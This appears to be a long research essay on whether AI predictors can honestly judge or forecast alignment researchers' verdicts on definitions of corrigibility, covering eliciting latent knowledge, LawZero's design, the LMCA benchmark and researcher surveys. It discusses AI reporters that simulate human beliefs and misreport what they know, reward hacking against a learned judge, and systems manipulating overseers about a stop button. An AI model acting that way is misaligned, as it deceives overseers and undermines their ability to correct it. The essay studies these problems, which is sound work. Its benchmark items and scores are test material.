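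A panel's opinions can also change for the worse. Researchers might read a brilliant but mistaken essay a month before the survey, or tire of an idea that still deserves attention. A predictor that forecasts such a change should not defer to the resulting opinions. Researchers can also share an error, in which case ten endorsements may be little better evidence than one.

A panel also differs from a future self in what it knows. Your future self will normally remember most of what you know now, so its opinion takes your present evidence into account. The panel has not read everything the predictor trained on, and may not have thought of an argument the predictor can construct. *Reflection and Disagreement* allows for this, since it gives most advisers some influence on our opinions but not the complete authority of the weather forecaster.

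### When there is no definite answer

The direct answer and the forecast also differ when A has no definite truth value, as may happen on the normative reading. The formula then gives no result, but the forecast is just as meaningful.

A predictor might still return a number. Bengio and colleagues want their system to handle ambiguous wording by spreading its probability over the possible meanings instead of confidently choosing a wrong one. Suppose it gives equal weight to the formal and conceptual readings of "adequate", and assigns D a 90% chance of being adequate on the first and 10% on the second. It will then output 0.5, which reflects uncertainty about what the question means, though a reader could mistake it for ignorance about D.

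In other cases the panel's verdict may nearly settle the question. If "the informal idea of corrigibility" means the idea that alignment researchers have in mind, they have some authority over what it includes. Such a panel might endorse 95% of adequate definitions and only 5% of inadequate ones. With the same prior of 0.2, certainty that the panel would endorse a definition would raise P(A) to 0.83, and a forecast of 0.7 would raise it to 0.58. The panel's authority is limited, because people often don't know what their own idea includes until they meet an awkward case. Someone who has never considered a system that talks its overseers out of pressing the stop button may endorse a definition that allows it, and would withdraw the endorsement after hearing the case.

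### What a gap between the answers could show

Suppose the predictor answers the direct question with 0.3 and forecasts an endorsement with probability 0.8. If its probabilities are coherent, it must also give a probability of at least 0.5 to the panel endorsing an inadequate definition. D is adequate in at most 30 of the 80 percentage points in which the panel says yes, which leaves at least 50. In general:

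P(V and not A) ≥ P(V) − P(A)

The gap between the two answers suggests that the panel is likely to make a mistake. A user needs both answers to see this, because from the forecast alone they would conclude only that D is probably popular, and the direct answer alone is a number that nobody can check.

The user can then ask for reasons. In the LawZero design, the system can return the intermediate statements behind a probability. One of these might describe a system that satisfies D while manipulating its overseers. Researchers can examine that case and accept or reject it without trusting the predictor. If someone had asked about Harms's formula for power in 2024, a predictor that could do the arithmetic might have given a low probability that the formula was right and a high probability that its few readers would not object to it. The predictor would have explained the difference with the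 counterexample that Harms later found.

A gap in the other direction is harder to use. If the direct answer is 0.8 and the forecast is 0.3, the predictor rates the definition as probably good but predicts that the panel will probably reject it. The predictor's reasons would have to show that no serious counterexample exists, and researchers can't check that the way they can check a single counterexample. They could still look at the objections it expects from the panel and see whether it has good replies.

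Some gaps come from the predictor's mistakes. It might have used the formal reading of "adequate" in one answer and the normative reading in the other. Bengio and colleagues also describe a neural network's quick answers as potentially incoherent, so two answers may not fit any single set of probabilities. The user can test for this by asking separately for P(V and not A). If the first two answers were 0.3 and 0.8, this probability must lie between 0.5 and 0.7. If the predictor returns 0.2, the gap is probably noise.

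Even a coherent gap between the forecast and the direct answer is only as reliable as the direct answer, because a record of accurate forecasts supports only the forecast of 0.8. Bengio and colleagues propose comparing their system's answers to factual questions with its answers about what people said on the same claims, as one check on whether it distinguishes the two. A predictor whose answers always matched would fail this check.

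### Systems that report what people would believe

Drawing a conclusion from a gap assumes that the predictor answers the direct question, but it might instead give the answer that people would give. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this problem with a toy example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. An AI system guards a diamond by operating a vault full of machinery, and a prediction model forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The prediction model correctly predicts the misleading video, so it must represent the tampering internally. The developers want to train another component, the reporter, to use the information in the prediction model to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

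They can train the reporter only on cases where people are confident of the answer. Two very different reporters would do perfectly on those cases:

- The direct translator looks up what the prediction model has worked out and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video.

The direct translator and the human simulator disagree only when the video would fool a person, which is when the developers need the truth. Nothing in the training data favours the direct translator. If people made mistakes in the labels, training would favour the human simulator, because it copies the mistakes.

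One of Christiano and colleagues' ideas for improving the labels was to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the data, since the operator knows what happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one that an observer doesn't check. A reporter that copied this observer would now score worse. But a reporter that simulated a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred, would score as well as the direct translator and still miss an attack that relied on physics no human understands. Giving the operator AI assistants doesn't fix this, because the reporter can then simulate a better-informed human.

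A human simulator asked whether D is adequate would forecast the researchers' verdict instead. It would answer 0.8 both to that question and to the question about the panel. Matching answers might therefore mean that the predictor has evaluated D and reached the same conclusion as the researchers, or that it never evaluated D.

Christiano and colleagues consider only a "narrow" version of the problem, in which a reporter fails only if it understands the question, knows the right answer and still gives one that is unambiguously wrong. They chose the diamond example because whether a diamond is in a room is not a philosophically difficult question. They set aside borderline cases and deeply confusing situations, which probably excludes most questions about corrigibility. A complete solution to the narrow problem would not tell us whether a predictor's answer about D was its own.

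### An impossibility result

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They model the world as a set of variables that influence one another. Developers can observe some of these variables, and the rest are latent. In one example, developers train a system to answer questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. They can check its answers about rainfall but not about sunshine, which no instrument records. In the paper, an answer is honest if it gives the value that the system itself considers most probable.

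They prove two results about systems that perform optimally under any change in their environment and are rewarded in training for matching an evaluator's best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the system can learn their pattern, every such system ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator. This second result holds for any training strategy that doesn't favour one system over another when both perform equally well in training. For example, a system trained on an engineer's labels of computer code as correct or incorrect may learn to detect errors, or to predict the engineer's labels. The two policies give different labels when the errors are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

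Sometimes a latent variable becomes observable. Astronomers inferred that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle saw it through a telescope, about one degree from its calculated position. A predictor's earlier answers about Neptune could then have been checked. No comparable observation will show whether D is adequate. Friedl and colleagues also assume that every question refers unambiguously to a variable and that the system and its developers share the same variables. The adequacy of D may meet neither condition, so the theorems describe a setting that is, if anything, easier than this one.

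### LawZero's answer

Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as the Scientist AI. One of them, Francis Rhys Ward, also co-wrote the LawZero paper, which concedes that the problem is "not fully resolved" but argues that the design reduces it.

The argument builds on the rule that the predictor must assign a probability to each recorded claim. Bengio and colleagues expect one fact to explain many records. If a compound has a certain property, this explains why a chemist reported it, why a textbook repeated it and why a measurement came out as it did. A predictor that represented only what people say would need a separate explanation for each record. Training favours shorter explanations, so it should favour the facts. The system also has to write out the statements behind its slower, reasoned answers and give each one a probability. Reasoning that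 looks plausible but doesn't support its conclusion makes those probabilities inconsistent, and training penalises the inconsistency.

If this works, the training strategy would not treat the direct translator and the human simulator the same, and the second theorem would not apply. But Bengio and colleagues call it an assumption that facts will dominate the explanations, and say people should test it on a real system.

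The assumption looks weakest for conceptual questions. The shape of the Earth explains what people say about it, but it also explains satellite orbits and ships' logs. The adequacy of D would explain some things besides opinions, such as whether people keep finding counterexamples, but it would mostly explain why researchers call D adequate. The claim that researchers find D convincing explains that just as well. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Bengio said that for most topics people would like to ask about, there is no ground truth, only people's statements, which often contradict each other. His remedy is the same rule about assigning a probability to the underlying claim. That rule makes the predictor produce a number for A, but it doesn't ensure that the number reflects whether A is true.

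Bengio said in his 2025 talk that he could not completely rule out that the meaning of such hidden claims might drift. He suggested testing whether the system understands them as an ordinary language model would. That seems a sensible test for "the diamond is in the room". But people argue over what "D is adequate" means, and an ordinary model's understanding of it largely reflects what people say, so the test might reward the human simulator.

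In the same talk he offered a guarantee that, with enough data and computation, users can trust the system when it confidently calls a statement true or false, though it may still keep things from them. In the worst case, he said, it would confirm only what humans would say can be deduced. This suits a guardrail, which can block an action when it is unsure whether the action is harmful. It is less useful for D, since an honest answer about a disputed definition will often be neither a confident true nor a confident false, so the guarantee won't cover it. LawZero's safety theorem doesn't help either, because it concerns predictors that make many coordinated errors about harm. A predictor that presented researchers' opinions as facts about corrigibility would not count as dangerous in that sense.

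Another approach is to tell the model during training how good its evaluator is. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model with evaluators of varying quality, then asking it to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. The approach is motivated partly by earlier evidence that models often have relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. For example, they can estimate whether their own answers are correct. Developers can tell which evaluators are better at judging code or arithmetic, but for definitions of corrigibility they would have to know which researchers have the best judgment, which is nearly the question they started with.

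### The proposed limit on questions about agents

A user who wants to look for a gap between the direct answer and the forecast of the researchers' verdict has to ask for both. But the public interface that Fornasiere and colleagues propose would refuse to forecast the verdict, along with all other questions about how agents would behave. Users would be left with only the direct answer, which might be a disguised forecast anyway. They can't measure its accuracy, whereas they could have scored the forecast.

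Fornasiere and colleagues designed the rule to stop misuse, such as the extraction of dangerous recipes, and did not have surveys of researchers in mind. They are only optimistic that it "may suffice" together with the restriction to factual questions. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio agreed that there is a related risk, that someone could turn an honest predictor into an agent by asking which actions would achieve a goal.

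An exception for yes-or-no verdicts would be easy to write, but it could be abused. The forecast "at least seven of these ten researchers will answer yes in March" contains no recipe, but a patient user could ask whether a panel of chemists would approve each step of a synthesis and assemble the recipe from the answers. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that another copy of the system could filter questions by estimating how much harm an answer would cause. Such a filter could allow a forecast about definitions of corrigibility and block one about chemistry, but only if the interface screened questions by likely harm and dropped the general ban on questions about agents.

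## How closely do current models match experts' judgments of conceptual arguments?

To forecast what a panel would say about a definition of corrigibility, a predictor needs to know which objections the panel will find convincing. The most detailed evidence on whether current models can predict this comes from LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), the dataset for which Cooper and colleagues defined conceptual questions. Researchers and models rated the same critiques of argumentative texts, and the test measures how far the models' ratings are from the researchers'.

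The two main versions are the one described in the 2025 paper, which has 951 rated critiques, and a larger one from August 2026, which has 1,461. Nearly all the published detail on how well the researchers agreed with one another is about the 2025 version.

### Positions and critiques

Each item pairs a position (a text that makes a claim or an argument) with a critique meant to refute it. The 2025 version has 442 positions. The team adapted 168 of them from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and forums, and took others from philosophy coursework or older debate datasets. The subjects include AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics. Only a small minority of items concerned AI safety or decision theory at the time of an early release, according to the team's announcement, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*.

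Language models wrote 478 of the 951 critiques. The team generated a large number of critiques, had its best automated judges rate them, and kept many that the judges disagreed on. It also kept some that the judges were right to rate highly and some that they overrated. The model-written critiques are therefore harder to judge than a random sample of the generated ones would be.

One position is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers think impossible. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. In one critique, the objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is plausible but mistaken, because the premise only reports what someone believes, and a person can report a moral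 belief without sharing it. Three researchers gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another critique, the objection is that if Aunt Dahlia has moral beliefs, then calling all her beliefs true is itself a moral claim, so the premises are not purely factual. The same researchers rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the first critique a score of 0.9. It wrote that the premise describes a belief, but still concluded that the premise contains a hidden "ought". Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion without thinking very much.

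### The seven ratings

Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

- Centrality is how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength is how far the critique succeeds in refuting those claims.
- Correctness is the proportion of the critique that is true.
- Clarity is how well a careful reader can pin down what the critique means.
- Dead weight is the proportion of the text that contributes nothing to the argument.
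- Single issue is whether the critique keeps to one point.
- Overall is how good the critique is, all things considered.

The most important quantity is centrality multiplied by strength. A product of 0.25 means the critique refutes a quarter of the position, so someone who fully believed the position should lower their credence to 0.75. Raters start from this product when choosing the overall rating, then adjust for insight, clarity and errors.

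Centrality and strength are hard to separate. One critique in the dataset argues that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, still forces voters to think strategically. Emery Cooper gave it a centrality of 0.50 and a strength of 0.67, while Lukas Finnveden gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are almost the same, at 0.34 and 0.32. The researchers therefore don't try to settle differences over centrality or strength alone.

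Several rules in the rubric would affect how raters score critiques of a definition of corrigibility. When a position is ambiguous, raters mainly use the plausible reading on which the critique does worst, so an objection that refutes only the formal reading of "adequate" would score low if the conceptual reading were just as plausible. A critique also loses strength if an obvious small change to the position would avoid it, but if the position proposes a method, the loophole counts in full. For example, the objection that the toy stop-button definition permits manipulation can be avoided by adding a clause against manipulation, so it would score higher if raters treated the definition as a proposed training method than if they treated it as a claim about a concept.

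Raters must also judge a critique as if they had never heard it before. A well-known objection can still get full marks, as long as someone could write the position without already accounting for it.

### Blind rating, then discussion

Except in some early ratings, raters don't see who or what wrote a critique, or the tags attached to it. They can often guess the author anyway, since model-written text is easy to recognise. Rating a short pair takes about 5 to 15 minutes, and some critiques take more than half an hour.

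Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques. Caspar Oesterheld rated 211, Alexander Kastner 130 and Chi Nguyen 103, and two more researchers rated smaller numbers, for a total of 1,458 ratings. When two raters differed widely, they discussed the critique. A rater who had overlooked something could add a new rating with an explanation, and the old rating stays in the dataset. Cooper also rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the best automated judges. This improves the ratings, but it also means that models influenced some of the human ratings used to score models.

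### Turning ratings into a score

One way to score a judge is to check how it orders pairs of critiques of the same position. If Cooper rated one critique 0.45 and another 0.43, a judge that reverses their order gets a penalty of 0.02, the difference between the ratings. A judge that rates them equally gets a penalty of 0.01, and a judge that orders them correctly gets none. The final score averages these penalties within each position and then across positions. The penalty is small when the ratings are close, which makes sense because a difference of 0.02 may be noise.

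The other score, which the paper calls the custom weighted loss, compares the ratings directly. For each critique it adds up the absolute differences between the judge and the human rater:

loss = 0.5 × (difference in overall rating) + 0.2 × (difference in centrality × strength) + 0.1 × (difference in clarity) + 0.1 × (difference in correctness) + 0.05 × (difference in dead weight) + 0.05 × (difference in single issue)

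If the human rater found the critique very unclear, only the overall and clarity ratings count, with equal weight.

On the first Aunt Dahlia critique, Opus 4 differed from Cooper by 0.9 on the overall rating, 0.9 on centrality times strength and 1 on correctness, so its loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73. Oesterheld differed from Cooper only on correctness, by 0.2, so his loss was 0.02.

Both scores have weaknesses. The pairwise score can use only positions with at least two critiques, and few positions have both good and bad ones. The custom loss depends partly on how generous or strict a judge is. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, did slightly better than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the custom loss (0.312 against 0.319) but was much worse at ranking critiques (0.152 against 0.115, where random guessing scores 0.173). Squared error would have been a worse measure still, because only a few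 of the best models had a lower squared error on the overall rating than a judge who gave every critique the dataset's average rating, a little over 0.3.

### How the 2025 models did

GPT-5, released in August 2025, did best on both scores, with a pairwise error of 0.080. Random guessing should get half of the total weight wrong, which is an error of 0.173, so GPT-5 got about 23% of the weight wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 had an error of 0.090, GPT-4o from 2024 had an error of 0.146, and the weakest models did no better than chance. Newer and larger models generally did better, as they do on other tests. Cooper and colleagues had thought this might not happen, because training models more heavily to please users might make them worse judges of arguments.

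Letting a model reason for longer before answering made little difference. Opus 4.1 went from 0.090 to 0.086, but Claude Sonnet 4 went from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers' best guess was that companies mostly train this kind of reasoning on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and that the skill doesn't carry over to conceptual arguments.

A loss of 0.2 means little without knowing how far experts differ from one another. Three researchers rated enough of the same critiques as Cooper to allow a comparison with GPT-5, using her first ratings as the target:

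| Second rater | Shared critiques | Second rater's loss | GPT-5's loss on the same critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 ± 0.016 | 0.208 ± 0.018 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 ± 0.023 | 0.204 ± 0.033 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 ± 0.024 | 0.211 ± 0.026 |

All three researchers matched Cooper's judgments more closely than GPT-5 did. GPT-5's loss was about 50% larger than Oesterheld's and about 30% larger than Kastner's.

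Oesterheld's 0.139 also helps estimate the agreement ceiling, the best match with expert ratings that any judge could reach, given that experts disagree with one another. A perfect judge would not score zero, because some of Cooper's first ratings contained slips that she later corrected. But Oesterheld makes mistakes too, so a perfect judge should do at least as well as he did. The ceiling is probably somewhat better than 0.139, which leaves the model further behind than it appears in the table. Cooper and colleagues concluded that the best models were "beginning to get close to expert performance".

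### What eight hours of discussion changed

To learn more about the ceiling, the team had up to six researchers rate the same 52 critiques, which covered 19 positions. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner rated all of them. They rated without seeing one another's scores, then discussed the results for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. Their instructions were to change a rating only because of a point about the argument, never just because the others disagreed.

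The team then used the average of everyone's final ratings to approximate the truth. Against that average, the researchers' initial ratings had losses of between 0.081 and 0.127, and their final ratings between 0.058 and 0.069. GPT-5's loss was 0.169. The comparison slightly favours the researchers, since each of them contributed to the average and GPT-5 did not.

Before the meetings, Cooper rechecked most of her own ratings against the best automated judgments available. This reduced her loss from 0.123 to 0.077, though she felt that most of the benefit came from looking again rather than from the models. A careful researcher's first answer can therefore differ from her second about as much as it differs from a colleague's.

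GPT-5 also came closer to the group's final average (0.169) than to Cooper's first ratings of the same critiques (0.206). The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be chance. But averaging and discussion may also remove individual slips that no model could predict, which would make a group's considered judgment easier to predict than one person's quick one.

Most of the large initial disagreements were about what a text meant or how much detail a refutation needs. After discussion, raters were within 0.3 of one another on nearly every critique. In one case, raters held opposite views about whether a critique's conclusion was correct but still largely agreed on how strong the critique was. The approach relies on this kind of agreement, but this is a single critique, and the raters had just spent hours talking to one another, so it is more an illustration than a test.

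Three large disagreements remained. In one, raters still found each other's readings of the text implausible. Another concerned a critique of the position that lack of money does not reduce anyone's freedom, because only outside interference can do that. The critique compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removes their legs at birth. Both are in the same condition and, according to the critique, it is odd to call only one of them unfree to walk. Cooper rated the critique 0.35 overall, and three others rated it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. The raters disagreed about how compelling they found the example.

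The third disagreement was over a proposal to move households until every district matches the country's ethnic mix. A critique replied that people have a right to choose where they live. Overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, largely because raters disagreed about whether anyone making such a proposal has already considered that right.

Arguments about corrigibility often appeal to intuition or claim that a proposal already accounts for an objection. For example, the case of a system that talks its overseers out of wanting to press the stop button relies on the reader's intuition that such a system isn't corrigible. And a defender of the singular-target approach might say that its costs are already part of the proposal. If four researchers who share a rubric and have talked for hours still differ by 0.4 or more on such arguments, a predictor cannot be expected to match each of them.

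### The larger dataset and the Conceptual Reasoning Index

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) reports scores for newer models. Four of the six authors, including Cooper and Oesterheld, work at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The other two work at Anthropic, which makes the top-scoring model. By then LMCA had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 ratings. Rating each argument once takes 1,461 of those ratings and leaves 679, so at least 782 arguments have only one rating.

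The way of scoring LMCA also changed, so scores from 2025 and 2026 can't be compared directly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the published LMCA score as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Rating every argument too high by the same amount, such as 0.2, wouldn't lower a model's score, although it would mislead anyone who relied on the individual ratings.

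The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines LMCA with two other tests. LMCA counts for 60% and each of the others for 20%.

- ACCoRD measures whether a model's probabilities on conceptual issues are consistent. For example, a model should never give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The index uses 567 such constraints that the researchers checked themselves, out of nearly 14,000 that models generated.
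- DTBench asks multiple-choice questions about decision theory, mostly about agents who face accurate predictions of their own behaviour or who interact with copies of themselves. The index uses 407 questions that have correct answers.

ACCoRD tests the coherence that a user would need in order to learn from a gap between the direct answer and the verdict forecast.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score on 10 August 2026, at 73.6 (± 2.1), where random guessing scores 0. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91. They expect even the best possible ratings to score only about 85 on LMCA, because experts disagree with one another. With perfect scores on the other two tests, the index would be 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

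The gap of about 17 points isn't the gap on LMCA alone. Models are already close to the top on DTBench, where Claude Fable 5 scored 98%, so most of the remaining gap is on LMCA and ACCoRD. If Opus 5 had perfect scores on DTBench and ACCoRD, an LMCA score of 56 would give it an index score of 73.6. Cooper and colleagues say only that the best models are still well below the ceiling on LMCA and ACCoRD. Index scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will begin to saturate around August 2027.

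People outside the team have trouble producing comparable figures, because scores on such a test depend partly on the prompt and settings. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (September 2026), a paper on a different subject, included a side test on the 747 human-written LMCA critiques with a complete set of ratings. The team had not released its prompt for all seven ratings, so the researchers wrote their own and treated only the differences between models on that prompt as meaningful. They also had to rerun Qwen3.8-27B on a smaller set with a higher length limit because most of its responses were cut off mid-reasoning.

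### Training a judge on the ratings

The tests so far measured models as companies released them. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to improve a model, Qwen 3.6-27B, by training it on the experts' ratings. The model's weights are freely available. The researchers prompted it to answer with a single digit from 0 to 9 and no written reasoning. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so they averaged the ten digits, weighting each by its probability. This gives the same answer every time and takes much less compute than sampling several long answers.

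Training rewarded the model for putting its probability near the expert's rating, using a bell-shaped target centred on that rating. If the expert's rating corresponded to a 7, answering 6 reduced the reward slightly and answering 1 reduced it a lot. The bell shape also prevents the model from gaming the reward by splitting its probability between 0 and 1 to produce an average of 0.5.

The trained model did better than the base model on unseen critiques in all five train-test splits of the data, and closed about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, which reasoned at length before rating. Training for four times as long gave encouraging results, but this was tried on only one split. In that split, the error on unseen critiques fell from 0.111 before training to 0.076 after the normal run and 0.053 after the longer run, even though the longer run used fewer critiques.

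Most of the improvement came from rejecting bad critiques. On one test set, the researchers looked at critiques to which the human expert had given 0.1 or less:

| Poor critiques written by | Number | Base model's average rating | Rated 0.9 or higher by base model | Rated 0.9 or higher by trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| People | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

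Before training, the model gave near-perfect marks to about 17 of the 58 poor critiques written by models and about 4 of the 42 written by people. It might be responding to features of model writing such as fluency and confidence. The gap might also arise because automated judges helped choose which model-written critiques went into the dataset, which favoured critiques that judges overrate. The researchers think this selection was fairly weak, and it did not target Qwen specifically.

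The trained model's improvement held up on paraphrased critiques, which suggests that it had not merely learned to distrust a certain style. In two of the five splits it did worse than the base model on Mandarin translations, though longer training seemed to fix this. A judge could still be relying on cues that survive paraphrase. Cooper and colleagues had warned about one such cue in the 2025 dataset, where long critiques that the team wrote itself are almost always strong. A model can therefore score well by recognising who wrote a critique, without following the argument.

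The next step would be to use such a judge's ratings as the reward for training another model to write arguments. The researchers expect reward hacking to be a major challenge. A model in training tries a very large number of outputs and keeps what scores well, so it would tend to find the kinds of bad argument that the judge mistakes for good ones. The judge's accuracy on ordinary critiques would then be a poor guide to its accuracy on those arguments. The process that produced the 17 overrated critiques barely selected for fooling the judge, whereas training against the judge would select for it directly. The same problem would arise if developers trained a model to write definitions of corrigibility that get favourable verdict forecasts.

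### From ratings to a panel's verdict

A model that reached the LMCA ceiling would have learned to predict, about as well as anyone can, how Cooper and a few close colleagues rate arguments. Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments in the August 2026 version. The colleagues who checked her work share her rubric and many of her interests, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. A panel of ten alignment researchers could include people who reject parts of the rubric, or who would find the legless person's case either decisive or silly.

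A forecast of a panel's verdict must also estimate how much its members disagree, as with the ban on an agent causing its own shutdown. LMCA scores a model against an average, so a model can do well without predicting how widely researchers differ.

Ratings of arguments also aren't enough to predict a panel's conclusion. Suppose the centrality and strength of the manipulation objection to the toy definition multiply to 0.6. Someone who fully believed the definition should then lower their credence to 0.4. But members of a real panel don't start from full belief. One might have thought of the objection years ago and given the definition 0.3 from the beginning. Another might have a reply that the critique doesn't mention. A third might never have seen the objection and vote yes. To forecast their votes, a predictor would need to know what each member has already read and thought about. The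 rubric deliberately excludes this by asking raters to imagine that they know no critiques.

The rubric also gives no credit to "most philosophers think dualism is false" as a critique of dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the physical world, because it gives no reason. A verdict forecast makes this kind of claim about alignment researchers. A model could therefore be an excellent judge on LMCA and a poor forecaster of panels if it ignored how popular views are, or the reverse if it tracked only popularity.

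DTBench makes a similar distinction. According to Epoch AI, the full benchmark has 130 further questions about models' attitudes, such as what they recommend in Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, a highly reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it predicted that you would leave a second, smaller sum alone. Decision theorists have disagreed for decades about whether to take both. The attitude questions have no objectively correct answers, so they don't count towards the score. They could still be used to test forecasting, by asking a model which answer a named group of decision theorists would give. That would be closer to a verdict forecast than anything in the index.

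In an older experiment, *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett to try to reproduce his answers. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers from the model to each question without picking the best ones. Then they asked 425 people to find Dennett's answer among the five. The 25 experts on Dennett's work chose correctly 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and the 80% the researchers had expected. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose at least one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. Readers of a philosophy blog did about as well as the experts, and ordinary research participants did little better than chance.

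GPT-3 is far weaker than any model on the current LMCA leaderboard, so experts would probably find the test harder if it were repeated today. But the experiment tested whether readers could recognise an author, and an answer can sound like Dennett while defending a view he would have rejected. GPT-3 could also learn from decades of Dennett's books and papers. Most alignment researchers have published far less, and none of them will have written about a new definition of corrigibility when a model has to forecast their reaction to it.

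## What does a forecast add to simply surveying the researchers?

Anyone who wants to know what alignment researchers think of a definition can ask them. Several groups have surveyed researchers since 2024, mostly about priorities and risks rather than definitions. These surveys still give a fair idea of what a forecast of researchers' verdicts would have to improve on.

One of the latest surveys, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026), was posted on 30 July 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site used by many people who work on AI risk. Readers voted on 15 contested statements. The polls were part of a project by Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that tries to build compassion for all sentient beings into AI systems. A panel of researchers had already rated 14 of the statements in private, on a scale from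 −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). CaML announced a panel of 15 on the forum, but the published results list 14 members. The open poll drew 1,444 votes, about 96 per statement.

CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports the results. The panel and the forum voters leaned in opposite directions on some statements. The panel averaged +1.2 and the voters −1.2 on the statement that, at the margin, work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) matters more than work on existential risks. On another statement, 84% of voters agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools (used to study a model's internal workings), but the panel averaged only +0.4, with a wide spread.

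Some voters complained that their answers depended on how they read the wording. One forum user declined to vote because his answers could land anywhere on the scale, depending on the definitions. He suggested making each statement clear enough for a forecasting site such as Metaculus to publish. One statement was that if animals still exist after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), animal suffering "will not persist". Several voters took this to mean no suffering at all, which they thought impossible without wiping out animal life. CaML had meant a very large reduction, in the sense that France has "solved" hunger compared with 200 years ago. One voter had to change an answer "quite a lot" after reading a similar clarification.

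Voters disagreed most over whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. According to CaML, those who thought it does tended to compare the attention the community gives the issue with the moral stakes, while those who thought it doesn't compared that attention with what ordinary people give. Both groups could be right. CaML also couldn't tell whether people who voted in the middle of the scale had a considered neutral view or didn't know.

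### Who answers

Most earlier surveys asked about the field as a whole. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) found that alignment researchers generally did not think their field was on track to solve alignment, and that they were most excited about evaluations and interpretability and least excited about theoretical work, including work on corrigibility.

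O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical safety research, from 1 to 5, on importance and on how much progress $10 million could buy in two years. The top-ranked area, the study of which abilities emerge as models grow, got a 5 for importance from all three people who rated it. Respondents rated some areas, including eliciting latent knowledge, as important but too hard to advance on that budget.

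Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts more broadly ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe). The experts fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an agent that might escape control. One of the nine statements they rated is close to the shutdown problem: "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly." On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers averaged 1.29, industry professionals 2.71 and academics 2.93. The safety researchers' averages on all nine statements are multiples of 1/7, which suggests that only seven of them answered this part.

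In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risks, polled its attendees. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports a median probability of 25% that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power before 2100, and a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while the others leaned clearly towards spending less.

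| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and colleagues, 2024 | About 125 alignment researchers | Unknown | An open call on the forum LessWrong |
| O'Brien and colleagues, 2025 | 53 | About 10% of 515 | Authors of key papers in each area, plus others whom experts suggested |
| Field, 2025 | 111, of whom 9.3% were safety researchers | About 10% of 1,090 | Mostly authors from a large machine learning conference |
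| *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, 2026 | 59 | Not reported | Summit attendees who agreed to publication |
| CaML panel, 2026 | 14 | Not reported | Chosen by CaML |

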